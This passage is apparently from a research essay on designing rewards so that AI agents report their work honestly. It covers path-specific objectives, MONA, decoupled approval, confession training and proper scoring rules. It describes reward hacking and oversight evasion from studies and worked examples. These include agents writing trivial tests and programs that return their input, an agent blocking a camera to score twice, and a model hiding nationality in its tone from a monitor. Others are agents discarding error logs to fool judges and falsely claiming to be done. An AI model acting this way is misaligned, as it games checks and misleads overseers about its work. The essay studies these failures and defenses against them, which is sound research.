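They can't do this if the report's value depends on something else. In the version where the test checks the agent's claim, "done" earns 1 if the code passes and −1 if it fails, while "not done" earns 0. With the report held at "done", full effort yields $0.69-0.31-0.1=0.28$ and low effort yields −0.04, so the agent chooses full effort. If the report is held at "not done", the test result doesn't affect the reward, so the agent chooses low effort. If the default is "done" with probability $d$, drawn independently of everything in the run, the agent chooses full effort when $d$ is above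 about 0.24.

Real scoring rules often combine scores in ways other than addition. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents, multiplies the rest of a task's score by a safety score, which drops to zero if records show that the agent took a forbidden action. If a designer instead relied on the agent's own statement about whether it had broken any rules, holding that statement fixed at "no violations" would leave the rest of the score intact, while holding it fixed at "violation" would reduce the whole score to zero.

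When a language model is the judge, the reward has no separate term for the report that could be dropped. Deleting the closing message from the judge's prompt sets the report to a blank default, and the judge may draw conclusions from the blank, much as human raters did from a log that didn't mention CUDA. Replacing the message with a standard sentence might produce different verdicts than deleting it.

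### What experiments can't measure

The formula requires the default report for the same run, with the same luck. Experiments can't always provide this. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2005 theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, which locates the problem in variables that the action affects and that then affect the reward both along a path the objective keeps and along one it cuts. (Their statement of the condition has a stray "no" that reverses it, but their example makes the meaning clear.)

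For the coding agent with a test, the outcome affects the reward both through the test, which the objective keeps, and through the report, which it cuts. Suppose the default report is the one a truthful, hard-working agent would give, and the test again checks the claim. Evaluating low effort then requires knowing how often it would fail in runs where full effort would have succeeded. This can't be observed directly, because each run has only one level of effort.

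If full effort fixes every bug that low effort fixes, low effort is worth $0.4\cdot 0.8 - 0.3\cdot 0.6 = 0.14$. If success at one level of effort is independent of success at the other, low effort is worth $0.7\cdot(-0.04) = -0.028$. Full effort is worth 0.46 in both cases, so it is the better choice. But if the penalty for full effort were 0.5 instead of 0.1, full effort would be worth 0.06, and the best choice would depend on which assumption was true. Trying both levels of effort thousands of times would not show which one is true, because the success rates are 70% for full effort and 40% for low effort under both.

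The problem disappears when the judge adds the rewards, because the expected total then depends only on averages that experiments can measure. Designers can also draw the default report independently of the run. This removes the control incentive, although the result isn't exactly the path-specific effect. In a simulation, they can rerun a task with the same random numbers. This works less well for a language model, because a change in its level of effort changes the text it writes, and nothing in the new run then corresponds to the chance events in the old one.

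Carey adds that an agent with a good causal model of its environment may still lack the answers, because questions that compare two worlds describe situations that can never occur.

### A separate model that writes the summary

The fixed reporter could be a frozen language model that reads the agent's logs. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) uses such a design to predict benchmark scores rather than to set rewards. A model reads the task, the agent's steps, the agent's submitted patch and a reference patch. It then summarizes the goal, the code the agent explored, the edits and the overall path. Its instructions are to describe observable actions without inferring whether they were correct.

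That instruction prevents unfounded claims of success, but it also means that the summary omits whether the bug is fixed. The condition $r_1-r_0>1/3$ can hold only if the summarizer or the judge gets that information.

Logs can make this harder. *Don't Read the Log* (Xu, 2026) studied judges of AI-generated videos. Each video was supposed to show two events, such as a woman picking up a mug and then drinking from it. In 59 of the 109 videos, the second event was missing. The judges saw frames from each video, sometimes with a log that reported success. Treating "accept" as "done" gives the following values of $r_1-r_0$.

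| Judge | Frames only | Frames and a log reporting success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.86 | 0.84 |

If the coding agent were rewarded on verdicts this accurate, it would have reason to work hard when the three open Qwen models judged from the frames alone, but not when they also saw the log. Seeing the log made little difference to GPT-5.4-mini, or to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 on smaller samples. Telling the Qwen models to ignore the log helped only partly.

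A log can mislead a judge without any dishonesty. In a further test, the log contained only the plan and a line correctly recording that the video tool had run successfully. The 8B judge still accepted 72% of the failed videos. The planning agent, a language model, chose to regenerate the video every time the judge rejected it and never tried an easier way to get it accepted. But most of the failed videos were never regenerated because the judge had already accepted them. By the end, the judge had accepted every video, though only 28% showed both events.

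A separate summarizer can also pass its mistakes on to the judge. When Xu wrote the 8B model's verdict into the log, the 32B judge accepted 69% of failed videos instead of 25%. A careful judge may therefore be no more reliable than the model that writes the summaries.

### What the agent can do to the logs

A frozen summarizer is not rewarded for a false summary, but the agent may earn more reward by changing what the summarizer reads. The agent chooses which commands to run, what they print and whether they keep error messages. Some logs also include the agent's reasoning between steps, and *Gaming the Judge* found that this reasoning alone could change verdicts.

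```
effort --> outcome --> log --> frozen model's summary --> reward
effort --> cost
log setting --> log
log setting --> cost
```

Suppose the coding agent can discard error messages, with 0.05 deducted from its payoff for doing so, and must decide this before it knows whether the fix works. The summarizer's report is always correct when the log is intact. When the error messages are missing, it still reports successes correctly, but writes "done" after a failure with probability $h$. If the agent discards errors, its expected payoff is $0.55+0.3h$ with full effort and $0.35+0.6h$ with low effort. If it leaves the log alone and uses full effort, its expected payoff is 0.6.

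| Chance that a hidden failure becomes "done" ($h$) | Best policy |
|---|---|
| below 1/6 | full effort, normal log |
| 1/6 to 2/3 | full effort, errors discarded |
| above 2/3 | low effort, errors discarded |

If the summarizer trusts silent logs completely ($h=1$), the agent therefore slacks again, as it did under the credulous judge. It now misleads the judge through its tools, so checking its closing messages would not reveal the deception.

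One defense is to collect evidence where the agent can't edit it. Using collectors that the agent can't see, Ye and colleagues keep a trace of each run, audit logs from the services the agent uses, and a snapshot of the environment at the end. Of the problems their full method found, an ordinary language model judge missed 44% of the safety violations and 13% of the failures to recover from errors.

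*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) gives a judge tools for looking up what software recorded at each step of a run, including the final state. In one setup, the judge can't see the agent's reasoning or code and is instructed to judge "from what happened, not from any account of it." The instructions also warn that retrieved text may have been written to manipulate an AI agent. A snapshot of a file is trustworthy evidence of what the file contains, but not of whether the contents are true.

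Xu suggests deciding in advance what kind of evidence can settle each requirement and showing the judge only that evidence. For videos, the judge sees frames when it checks what happens on screen, and the log when it checks whether the agent planned before generating. This raised the share of videos that really showed both events to 86% with the 8B judge and 92% with the 32B judge. The cost per task tripled with the 8B judge because the agent now had to regenerate the failed videos. For a coding agent, test results could show whether the bug is fixed, and the log could show whether the agent made a backup first.

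All this evidence brings the reporter closer to determining the result, and a designer who knows the result can reward it directly. The separate summary is therefore most useful when no program can turn the evidence into a score and a judge has to evaluate a long task from a readable account of it.

### Influence without an incentive

The path-specific objective helps only if the protected variable is stable. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) shows how the objective can fail, using the example of a mobile game that matches a new player with a stronger opponent. The opponent wins with an expensive weapon, and the player concludes that the weapon was the reason and buys one. To prevent this, a designer might reward the matching system for the purchases the player would make if their ranking of the weapons had not changed.

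This works if the system is choosing between an opponent with an ordinary sword and one with a flashy sword that is no better. Either opponent teaches the player how to use a sword. With the ranking held fixed, the system predicts that the player will buy the cheaper sword whichever opponent it picks, so it has no reason to pick the one with the flashy sword.

Replace the flashy sword with an equally flashy mace. Losing to the mace raises the player's opinion of maces and also teaches them how to fight with one. These two changes almost always occur together in the data, so the system has little basis for determining whether players buy the mace because they overrate it or because they have learned to use it. If it attributes the purchases to skill, holding the ranking fixed changes nothing, and the system keeps picking the opponent with the mace. The few players who learned to use the mace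 without overrating it may be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who buys the mace because it looks nice, and whose behavior then determines how the system treats everyone.

A work report can have the same problem. Suppose a designer trains a reward model on a judge's past verdicts, then fixes the closing message at a default when computing rewards. In the training data, agents that wrote confident messages also wrote confident comments in their code. The reward model may attribute the good verdicts to the comments, so the agent would still gain by writing confident comments. To separate the effects of the message and the comments, the designer could change the message, leave the comments alone, and collect verdicts on the result.

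The researchers whose method Armstrong and Gorman criticized agreed that an agent can influence a variable as a side effect. They renamed the control incentive an "instrumental" control incentive to distinguish it more clearly from such side effects. Armstrong replied that the danger went beyond side effects, because the agent could learn to behave as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable.

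Another reply described a case where the cut helps. A site shows a user up to five posts, stopping at the first one the user doesn't click. The user clicks on each cat post with probability 0.5. The user clicks on a first panda post with probability 0.4, but anyone who does becomes a panda enthusiast and clicks on all the rest. Pandas therefore earn 2 clicks on average, and cats about 0.97. An agent that ignores the change in taste expects about 0.66 clicks from pandas, so it shows cats.

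Carey compares path-specific objectives with *impact measures*, which subtract reward when a variable moves away from a baseline. An impact measure gives the agent a control incentive to keep the variable near the baseline, whereas a path-specific objective lets it drift. Carey recommends impact measures when designers know what value the variable should have. A fixed baseline would be a poor choice for a report, because an agent penalized for departing from "not done" would be less likely to report real successes.

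Training that rewards only the work can still change how an agent writes about it, so there is little reason to assume that reports are stable. Small models overrated their own summaries even when the reward ignored the grades they gave. A designer can check for this by measuring how often the agent reports "done" on failed runs before, during and after training.

A frozen summarizer can also misreport because of its earlier training. Carey warns that whether a diagram shows an incentive can depend on which part of a system is labeled the agent. For example, a learning algorithm as a whole may benefit from shaping its future environment. If the diagram shows only the component that picks the action with the highest estimated value, this influence looks like a side effect, though the system is the same and the influence may be just as finely tuned to the objective. Similarly, a summarizer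 that no longer receives reward has no incentive in the current diagram, but if its developers trained it on human ratings, it may have learned to write summaries that sound successful.

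## Agents that write the tests for their own later work

A judge that ignores everything the agent says may still rely on a record that the agent shaped. Suppose a log shows that a program passed all ten tests. The agent didn't write that log entry, but if it wrote the tests, the entry may be little evidence that the program works. *MONA* studies a language model in this position. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a training method meant to stop agents from learning to take early steps that make later reward easier to earn.

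### Ten copies of one easy test

In the experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash reads a programming problem and writes ten tests, each with an input and the output a correct program should return. It then writes the program while it can still see the problem and the tests.

A frozen copy of Gemini rates the tests. A test gets 1 if its input is valid and its expected output is correct, 0.3 if only one of these holds, and 0 otherwise. The average rating, multiplied by 0.1, is the main reward for the first step. The reward for the second step is the share of the agent's own tests that the program passes, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The rater is not told to check whether the tests cover the problem. The researchers left this gap on purpose, to represent work that people can only partly check without the agent's help.

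```
tests --> rating --> first reward
tests --> share of tests passed --> second reward
tests ··> program --> share of tests passed
program --> score on hidden tests
```

The tests affect the second reward through the share of them that the program passes. This path has a similar effect to a report path, since the agent can use it to make a program look better without improving it, but the tests aren't a self-report because they don't describe the agent's work. Easy tests also fit the earlier definition of tampering, because they might still pass if someone broke a correct program, while thorough tests would start to fail.

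The baseline was ordinary reinforcement learning, in which both rewards reinforce the tests. The researchers trained on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation, and ran each method ten times. They told Gemini that it was a bad programmer, because it otherwise solved such problems too well for training to improve its performance.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were writing better programs, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. For a problem about capitalizing the first and last letter of every word, it tested only single words and the empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. After about 500 steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, the MONA agent called Python's sorting function, but the ordinary agent tested only the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and submitted a program that returned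 its input unchanged.

The researchers think the length penalty strengthened this behavior. Writing `return A` instead of `return sorted(A)` saves eight characters, which reduces the penalty by 0.016, but the shorter program passes only if every test list is already sorted. Later in training, the ordinary agent settled on programs that returned a constant.

The ordinary agent earned more of the reward it trained on but did worse on the hidden tests. The paper plots both scores over training but gives no final numbers.

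### Rewarding each step separately

Let $r_1$ be the reward for the tests and $r_2$ the reward for the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the tests that maximize $r_1 + \mathbb{E}[r_2]$. MONA chooses those that maximize $r_1$ alone, and then chooses the program that maximizes $r_2$. In general, the reward for action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a),$$

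where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The approval lets an agent learn useful first steps even though training gives them no credit for later results. In the test-writing experiment, the rating serves as the approval.

The researchers implemented this by splitting each attempt into one-step episodes before updating the model. Both methods used the same ratings and rewards, so the difference in results comes from which steps got credit.

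As an invented example, suppose thorough tests get a rating of 1 and the agent's program passes 70% of them, while easy tests get 0.8 and the program passes them all. With ratings weighted by 0.1 and length ignored, the ordinary agent compares $0.1+0.7=0.8$ with $0.08+1=1.08$ and writes easy tests. The MONA agent compares 0.1 with 0.08 and writes thorough ones. Lowering the rating of the easy tests to zero wouldn't deter the ordinary agent, because they would still earn 1 in total, still more than 0.8.

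Unlike a path-specific objective, MONA needs no default for the tests, because the first step's objective leaves out the second reward entirely.

### When easy tests get full marks

MONA removes one reason to write easy tests, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to write thorough ones. A rater following the instructions would give full marks to ten copies of a correct test. In an interview, Filan (2025) asked David Lindner, one of the researchers behind MONA, why the agent didn't write easy tests anyway.

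Lindner gave two answers. First, if easy and thorough tests earned the same reward, training wouldn't push the agent away from whatever it wrote at the start. Second, the rater probably scored fuller tests slightly higher, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. Lindner considers this preference realistic, since a person would also find ten identical tests odd. But the team never tested a reward for correctness alone, so we don't know how much of MONA's success depended on the rater's preference for fuller tests.

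A strict correctness reward might even favor easy tests. Both agents sometimes got expected outputs wrong, such as writing "Pandas" where the answer was "PandaS". If an agent gets a hard test's output right 80% of the time, that test earns $0.8 + 0.2\cdot 0.3 = 0.86$ on average, while an easy test it can't get wrong earns 1. An agent that maximized only the first reward would then choose the easy test.

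Today's agents can write good tests when nothing discourages them. In one comparison in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), test suites by three coding agents caught, on average, between 65% and 75% of deliberately inserted bugs, while human suites caught 54%. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) found that agents' tests in open-source projects contained somewhat more weak checks than human tests, though the gap was smaller than the researchers expected. When an agent writes weak tests, the cause may therefore be something other than a lack of skill.

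If designers have some trusted tests, they can reward thoroughness directly. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained one model to write both programs and tests, but rewarded the programs only on tests from the dataset. A generated test that accepts every correct program earns a point for each faulty program it rejects, while one that rejects a correct program loses a point for each faulty program it accepts. The test with the already sorted list would earn nothing for a program that returns its input unchanged, because that program passes.

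*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses two models with opposing rewards. One gets more reward when its programs pass the tests, and the other gets more when its tests make those programs fail. The roles are separate because a single model that can see its own code may write trivial tests, and the reward for passing them can offset any penalty. A reference solution supplies the correct answers, so the tester can't increase its reward by demanding wrong ones. The resulting programs did at least as well on benchmarks as those of models trained on human-written tests. But both methods need trusted tests or solutions, which the designers in MONA's scenario lack.

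*Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026) recommends a check that needs neither, which is to break the code on purpose and see whether the tests fail. Suppose an agent submits `return sorted(A)` with ten tests that all use the same sorted list. Deleting the sorting changes no test result, which shows that the tests are weak. But if the agent submits `return A`, changing the program to return nothing makes all ten tests fail, so the tests look strong. The check can therefore miss weak tests when the program passes them without solving the problem.

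### An agent that blocks a camera

MONA's gridworld has a longer chain of steps. An agent on a four-by-four board earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. The designers want only one box in the hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees one go in. The agent can get around this by pushing a box in front of the camera and then pushing both boxes into the hole. (In the fake-diamond gridworld, the agent added things to the camera's picture instead.)

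The approval came from the value function of an ideal policy, which gives the expected remaining reward after each action for a policy that pushes in only one box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from the MONA team's released results.

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Pushes in one box |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
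| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |

The researchers also started training from an agent that always blocked the camera, to test whether MONA had worked only because the agent never discovered this trick. MONA trained the behavior away. Cheating became more common when the researchers counted more future steps toward the objective. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more steps, they could count more future steps before cheating appeared.

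Heath's own experiments replaced the ideal approval with simple classifiers trained on examples of intended and cheating behavior. The best run never cheated, but it also did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings were run once. An agent that rarely finishes anything has few chances to cheat, so we can't conclude from this whether learned approval is safe. Heath didn't repeat the test-writing experiment.

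### Approval has to come before the results

In a third MONA experiment, a model summarized a loan application, then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through tone. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, it described the same finances more doubtfully for the English applicant than for the Welsh one. The model scored higher than is possible using cash flow alone, and its score fell sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities. The MONA agent reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality, and swapping the nationalities did not change its score.

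The researchers then had a frozen model read each summary and make the decision, and they now based the summary's approval on whether that decision earned reward. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone, because the tone influenced the frozen model too.

The test-writing experiment would probably fail in the same way if the overseer rated tests by having a frozen model write a program and counting how many tests the program passed, because easy tests would score best. The overseer instead has to judge whether the tests look useful, without seeing what they lead to.

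Accurate predictions can cause the same problem. Filan points out that approval is dangerous when the overseer correctly expects a high reward but doesn't see that it will come from a trick. Approval is safe if the overseer doesn't foresee that the trick will earn a high reward, or if the overseer foresees the trick and dislikes it. *MONA* gives the example of a prediction market on loan decisions. Traders who noticed the nationality hidden in the summary would forecast a high reward, and the overseer might approve the summary without knowing why the forecast was high.

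### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good plan whose early steps look pointless to the overseer. The researchers' example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a mistake. With perfect optimization, ordinary reinforcement learning earns at least as much measured reward as MONA. MONA did better on the hidden tests only because the measured reward was flawed.

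The agent can still surpass its overseer. Suppose the approval for an action equals the reward the overseer would expect to earn by taking over after it. At each step, the agent then picks the action that leaves the overseer in the best position. The researchers prove that this policy earns at least as much as the overseer's own. They nevertheless advise against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, for which they prefer better monitoring.

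MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the test-writing task, the agent can use the second step to write a program that recognizes each test input and returns the expected output. Lindner said this sometimes happened, more often under ordinary reinforcement learning, and that the length penalty was meant to prevent it. Agents can also cheat when the tests come from an independent source. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents that could run the tests while building a software library put the tested behavior into a throwaway demo and left the library unused or missing.

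A closing message is also a single step, so MONA does not change any incentive to lie in it. The researchers warn that letting an agent explain its action before the overseer rates it can make this kind of cheating more likely.

### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) addresses a case that MONA leaves open, in which an action corrupts the feedback on that same action. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to evaluate the other, called the *query*. Training then makes the query more or less likely, depending on the supervisor's approval.

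Suppose the agent can either work, which the supervisor rates 1, or tamper, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to the next feedback.

| Action carried out | Feedback if the query is "work" | Feedback if the query is "tamper" |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
| Tamper | 11 | 10 |

In ordinary training, the agent always gets feedback on the action it carried out, so working scores 1 and tampering scores 10. With decoupling, an agent that tampers half the time gets an average of 6 when it asks about working and 5 when it asks about tampering. Working scores 1 more than tampering however often the agent tampers, because the extra 10 is added equally often for both queries.

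The proof makes the same point for any policy $\pi$. Let $\delta(k)$ be the true approval of query $k$ and $c$ the corruption. The average update is

$$\mathbb{E}[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)] = \mathbb{E}[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(k)].$$

The corruption is a separate factor because it depends on the action carried out, which is independent of the query. The last factor is zero because the action probabilities add up to one, so any increase in the probability of one action is cancelled by decreases in the others.

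Uesato and colleagues tested this in REALab, the simulated world where pushing blocks corrupts the agent's feedback. The agent had to collect apples, including a large one behind a locked door.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
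| Feedback the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

These are averages of two runs, and the two approval rows use the same learning algorithm. Most of the improvement came with the switch to approval, which the agent optimizes one step at a time, as in MONA. An agent trained this way still tampered when it came across a block on its way to the apples, but it didn't seek blocks out. Decoupling reduced tampering to the rate of an agent that could gain nothing from it.

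*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) describes decoupling as an especially pure form of feedback on actions rather than outcomes. Decoupled feedback is harder to give because the supervisor has to judge actions the agent didn't take. Decoupling's guarantee assumes that the supervisor's true approval is accurate and that an action corrupts the feedback on every query by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider the second assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call *self-aggrandizing* actions, which raise the feedback specifically on queries about themselves.

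A false report can be such an action. Suppose a task has failed and the supervisor gives accurate messages 1 and inaccurate ones 0. The agent sends one message and asks the supervisor to rate a second, which it drew independently. If the supervisor's only information is the first message, then after reading "done" the supervisor gives 1 to a second message of "done" and 0 to "not done". After reading "not done", the supervisor gives the opposite ratings.

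If the agent writes "done" after a failure with probability $b$, the query "done" earns $b$ on average and "not done" earns $1-b$. Training therefore favors the true report, "not done", only if $b$ is below 1/2. The agents tested by Smyth and colleagues claimed to have finished in 53% of incomplete reviews, and at that rate training would make false claims more common. Without decoupling, either message would earn 1, because a supervisor who believed it would judge it accurate.

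Decoupling also fails if the agent writes a description of each action it asks about. In the two-action example, if the description makes tampering sound 2 points better, tampering scores 2, compared with 1 for working. This advantage depends on the query, so it doesn't cancel.

A supervisor who learns of the failure from records the agent can't edit will rate "not done" higher, whichever message the agent sent. But ordinary approval would then favor the truthful message too, so decoupling would add nothing.

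## Reports that earn a separate reward for honesty

Taking a report out of the reward removes the incentive to lie in it, but gives the agent no incentive to tell the truth. A designer can add one by asking for a second report and rewarding it only for honesty. OpenAI describes such a method in *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) and sets it out in full in a December 2025 paper, *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*.

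### Two texts and two rewards

The model first answers a request as usual. A system message then asks it for a *confession*, a report on that answer. The confession lists every explicit or implicit instruction that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls. A separate reward model scores the confession on how complete and accurate it is. That score affects only the training of the confession, so a model that cheated on a test can admit it and keep the reward it got by cheating.

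```
answer --> answer's judge --> answer reward
answer ··> choice of confession --> confession --> confession's judge --> confession reward
answer --> confession's judge
```

The graph has no arrow from the confession to the answer's judge, so the confession cannot affect the answer's reward. But the graph has a new report path from the choice of what to confess to the confession's own reward.

The answer can also affect the confession reward, because some answers are easier to report on. Suppose the coding agent always confesses truthfully, and the judge accepts 90% of its admissions of failure but only 60% of its claims of success, which are harder to check. The average confession reward is $0.7\cdot 0.6+0.3\cdot 0.9=0.69$ with full effort and $0.4\cdot 0.6+0.6\cdot 0.9=0.78$ with low effort. If training used this reward to reinforce the choice of effort, the reward would favor low effort.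 OpenAI avoids this by using the confession reward to train only the confession, much as MONA gives each step only its own reward.

Confessions don't improve the first answer. The coding agent with the credulous judge still earns the most reward by slacking and claiming success, but a reader can use honest confessions to identify the 60% of its runs that failed. OpenAI describes confessions as a tool for monitoring and diagnosis that doesn't prevent bad behavior.

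### When an admission pays

The judge that scores the confession doesn't need ground truth about whether the answer followed its instructions. If designers had that ground truth, they could penalize violations directly. Without it, the judge can be wrong, and a model might learn to fool it as it fools the judge that scores the answer.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that honesty is usually the easier way to earn the reward for a confession. They imagine a hard programming task in which an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so the model does best to use the trick. Suppose the confession's judge is just as easy to fool and believes a false denial half the time. The model can show exactly how the trick works, so an admission may convince the judge more than half the time.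 If it does, the model earns more by admitting the trick than by denying it.

To see what this requires of the judge, let $v$ be the probability that it accepts a true admission and $d$ the probability that it notices a fault the model has left out. An accepted confession earns 1, a rejected admission earns 0, and a concealment that the judge catches loses $L$. Admitting the fault pays if

$$v > (1-d) - dL.$$

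With no penalty ($L=0$), the model has reason to admit a fault rather than conceal it only if the judge accepts true admissions more often than it misses concealed faults. If the two rates are equal, the model has no reason to prefer either, and if the judge never recognizes a true admission, the model has no reason to make one.

A penalty helps only if the judge sometimes notices what is missing, because otherwise concealment always earns 1. With $v=0.95$, the penalty has to exceed 4 if $d=0.01$ and 49 if $d=0.001$.

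OpenAI tested the argument by using the same weak judge for the answer and the confession. The model had to write texts with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge was bad at counting. In one example, asked for a letter with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words, the model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whether or not the count was right. As training went on, the judge got worse at detecting violations in the answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly 100% of its violations.

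This is a favorable case for confessions. Checking the length of every sentence in a letter is tedious, but even a weak judge can check a single sentence that the model says is the wrong length. A comment on the post by Barak, Wu and colleagues describes a much harder case. A model does something wrong that people would struggle to notice, such as tampering with a measurement, and when asked about it, writes what a person would have concluded from the easily measured signs. The statement "this is fine" is then as hard to check as the original work, so $d$ is close to zero. Friedl and colleagues' proof about evaluators with predictable mistakes concerns the same danger.

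The commenter still expects confession training to help with present models, which are often bad at predicting which false statements a judge will accept. That seems right for obvious cheating. For subtle faults, a high confession score would be weak evidence of honesty unless someone had planted the faults and knew their details.

The path to the second judge also permits errors in the other direction. A model can list several trivial faults and omit the serious one, or confess to something it didn't do. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct about four traits that nobody had trained it to have, including self-promotion and inventing citations. The model admitted to each trait in 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5%. Some admissions may have been true, since ordinary models do invent citations. Training will encourage false admissions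 if a judge accepts them more readily than true claims of compliance.

Judges may well have this bias. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) asked language models to decide from verified records whether a reporter was honest. Three large models reliably caught lying reporters but sometimes judged honest ones to be lying, depending on irrelevant details such as which letter stood for "honest". The experiment didn't involve confessions, but a confession judge with the same weakness would penalize a model for truthfully reporting that nothing had gone wrong.

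### How many violations go unconfessed

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and evaluated it on tasks designed to provoke bad behavior, most of them unlike its training tasks. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of runs.

That figure is a share of all runs, including those in which the model did nothing wrong. If the model broke its instructions in half the runs, 4.4% of runs would mean that 8.8% of violations went unconfessed. If it broke them in a tenth of the runs, 44% would. A reader of confessions needs to know how often the model confesses when it has broken its instructions, and a DeepLearning.AI report, *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, comes closer to giving that rate. In 11 of 12 evaluations, the model confessed to at least half of its violations. In the other, it concealed or missed more than half.

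According to OpenAI, most failures to report a fault happened because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realize it had made a mistake. A reward for honesty can't make a model report a fault it doesn't know about. Whether the model was mistaken or dishonest matters less to the user, who gets the same false assurance either way.

OpenAI also trained a control model without confessions, which would show whether confession training hurts performance on the main task, but its announcement doesn't include the result. A related method provides some encouraging evidence. In *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026) trained agents to report covert misbehavior through a dedicated tool and found that the agents kept their general capabilities.

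Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a somewhat improved version of the training. When the model had behaved well, training changed its confessions little, since the untrained model already tended to report good behavior or not mention it. When the model had behaved badly, the trained version was more likely to list the behavior as a failure to meet an objective, while the untrained version was often unsure whether the behavior had happened.

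They also gave a monitor the confession, the model's *chain of thought* (the reasoning it writes before answering), or both. In many tests, the monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, though adding the confession to the chain of thought sometimes helped. Many of these tests were about whether a hint had influenced the answer, and a confession form about broken instructions doesn't prompt the model to report that. Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer every question on the form honestly and still leave out a problem nobody thought to ask about. But confessions still worked when the model wrote no chain of thought.

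They propose adding confession training to all the tasks used in ordinary reinforcement learning, which is possible because the judge needs no correct labels. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentioned confessions as one way the company could monitor models in future. OpenAI had not described them as an established safeguard by then. Astra was already more truthful about its work than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which misrepresented its work about four times as often on coding tasks chosen to provoke misleading final messages. OpenAI doesn't attribute this improvement to confessions.

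### Rewarding stated probabilities

When the truth eventually becomes known, a formula can replace the confession's judge. Suppose the coding agent states a probability $r$ that its fix works, and a test later gives $x=1$ if it does and $x=0$ if it doesn't. A *scoring rule* $S(r,x)$ turns the two numbers into a reward. The rule is *proper* if an agent that believes the probability is $p$ can't expect to earn more by stating anything else:

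$$p\,S(p,1)+(1-p)\,S(p,0) \;\ge\; p\,S(r,1)+(1-p)\,S(r,0) \quad\text{for every } r.$$

It is *strictly proper* if every other statement earns less.

One strictly proper rule is $S(r,x)=1-(x-r)^2$. The table compares it with two rules that aren't proper, for an agent that believes its fix has a 70% chance of working.

| Stated probability | Reward equals the statement | One minus the error | One minus the squared error |
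|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The first rule is the one that taught small models to give themselves top grades. The second seems fair, since it penalizes errors, but the agent still does best to claim certainty. Under the third, the expected reward is

$$1 - p(1-p) - (r-p)^2,$$

so a misstatement costs the square of its distance from the agent's real belief, and the truth is the best answer.

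A proper rule rewards accurate statements about the work, however good or bad it is. An agent that deliberately breaks the code can state a probability of 0 and earn 1 every time, while the agent above earns 0.79 on average. Designers therefore need to keep this reward out of the objective for the work itself, as with confessions.

The outcome alone can also be a poor standard for judging a stated belief. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that gather evidence before committing to an answer. In one task, a red cylinder is under one of four cups. The agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, so the honest statement is "Possible: cups 2, 4". If a judge who knows the answer scores the share of named cups that are correct, this statement earns 1/2. Naming only cup 4 earns either 1 or 0, which also averages 1/2, so the agent has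 no incentive to admit its uncertainty.

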